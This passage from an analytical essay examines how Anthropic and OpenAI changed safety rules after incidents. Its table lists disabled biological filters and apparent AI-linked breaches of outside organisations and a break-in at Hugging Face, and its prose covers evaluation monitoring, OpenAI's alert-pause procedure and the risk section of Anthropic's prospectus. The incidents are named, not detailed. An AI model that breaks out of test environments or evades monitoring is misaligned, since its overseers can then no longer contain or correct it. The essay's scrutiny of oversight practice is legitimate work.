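| Anthropic's missing filters (2025–26) | None of the RSP changes that the August risk report lists appears to address it | The reason someone gave for applying the setting |
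| Anthropic's breaches of three organisations (2026) | Tightened: outside testers must seal their test environments by default, set explicit limits and monitor runs live | Earlier proposals to monitor evaluations, and the replies |
| OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face (2026) | Tightened: monitoring is mandatory for all tool-using training and evaluations of its most capable models | The cost estimates OpenAI used when it decided what to monitor |

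Tightening a rule after a public failure is weak evidence of motive, because almost any company would do it with regulators watching. The decision to relax a rule in 2024 after a lapse is more interesting, because it has two plausible explanations. Staff may have discovered that the deadline made the tests worse, or the company may have found it easier to move the deadline than to meet it.

Dates would help to separate these explanations. Learning would be more likely if testers had complained about the three-month interval before anyone missed it, and convenience would be more likely if the complaint first appeared in the paperwork excusing the late test. It would also help to know whether Anthropic had considered hiring more testers and keeping the interval, and whether the six-month tests were more thorough, as the company had said they would be.

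OpenAI's new rules will offer a similar test of motive. Under the procedure OpenAI described, staff should pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* asked whether the next Preparedness Framework would make such emergency measures permanent. If OpenAI later narrows the monitoring, it could publish how many alerts it had raised and how many were real. Basing the decision on those figures would suggest that OpenAI had learned from the monitoring, whereas mentioning only the computing cost would suggest that it had narrowed the monitoring for convenience.

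### What Anthropic told its investors

A prospectus is the document in which a company describes itself to potential shareholders. Under US law, investors can sue over a material falsehood or omission in it, so it carries more legal risk than a blog post. Anthropic's prospectus became public in late October 2026. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press story, 93 of its 335 pages list risks.

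The risk lists in IPO filings resemble admissions against interest, but they also protect the company, because investors who have read a warning will find it harder to sue if the danger occurs. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the finance professor Jay Ritter notes that companies planning to go public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Anthropic's list includes the possibility that its models will develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place.

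A frank description of the danger was also risky because, as The State of AI pointed out, it would give plaintiffs' lawyers a filed document to quote. But an employee such as Hubinger, who had publicly agreed that the company had no plan yet, could contradict a mild description.

The prospectus also warns that safeguards may be "inadvertently disabled", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Two months earlier, Anthropic had reported that its biological filters had been inadvertently disabled for eleven months. American courts have sometimes found it misleading to describe something as a mere possibility when it has already happened. NDTV Profit does not say whether Anthropic mentions the gap elsewhere in the document, although the prospectus does cite the company's recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic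 AI risks to humanity*.

According to thezvi's reading, the prospectus claims that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI). He also reads it as ruling out slowing down alone. Anthropic would accept outside evaluators inside the company, but the rest of its plan for pacing development depends on the whole industry. NDTV Profit reports a warning that other developers may not adopt similar safety measures, which would leave risks that Anthropic can't remove by itself.

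This is good evidence that Anthropic thinks falling behind would hurt its business. It is much weaker evidence that commercial pressure caused any particular change in its safety rules, because a company selling shares has reason to advertise a commercial motive that it might hide when explaining a looser safety policy to the public. In a prospectus, a promise to give up revenue for safety would go against the company's interest, and thezvi thinks Anthropic downplayed its willingness to do that. Amodei's announcement five weeks later that the company's next model would be delayed gives his reading some support, though Anthropic may instead have changed its mind in November.

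More evidence may come from the Securities and Exchange Commission. Its staff usually send a company questions about its draft prospectus and later publish the letters and the replies. If they asked Anthropic how its safety commitments might affect its revenue, the company would be stating, on a known date and under legal liability, how much it expected those commitments to cost.
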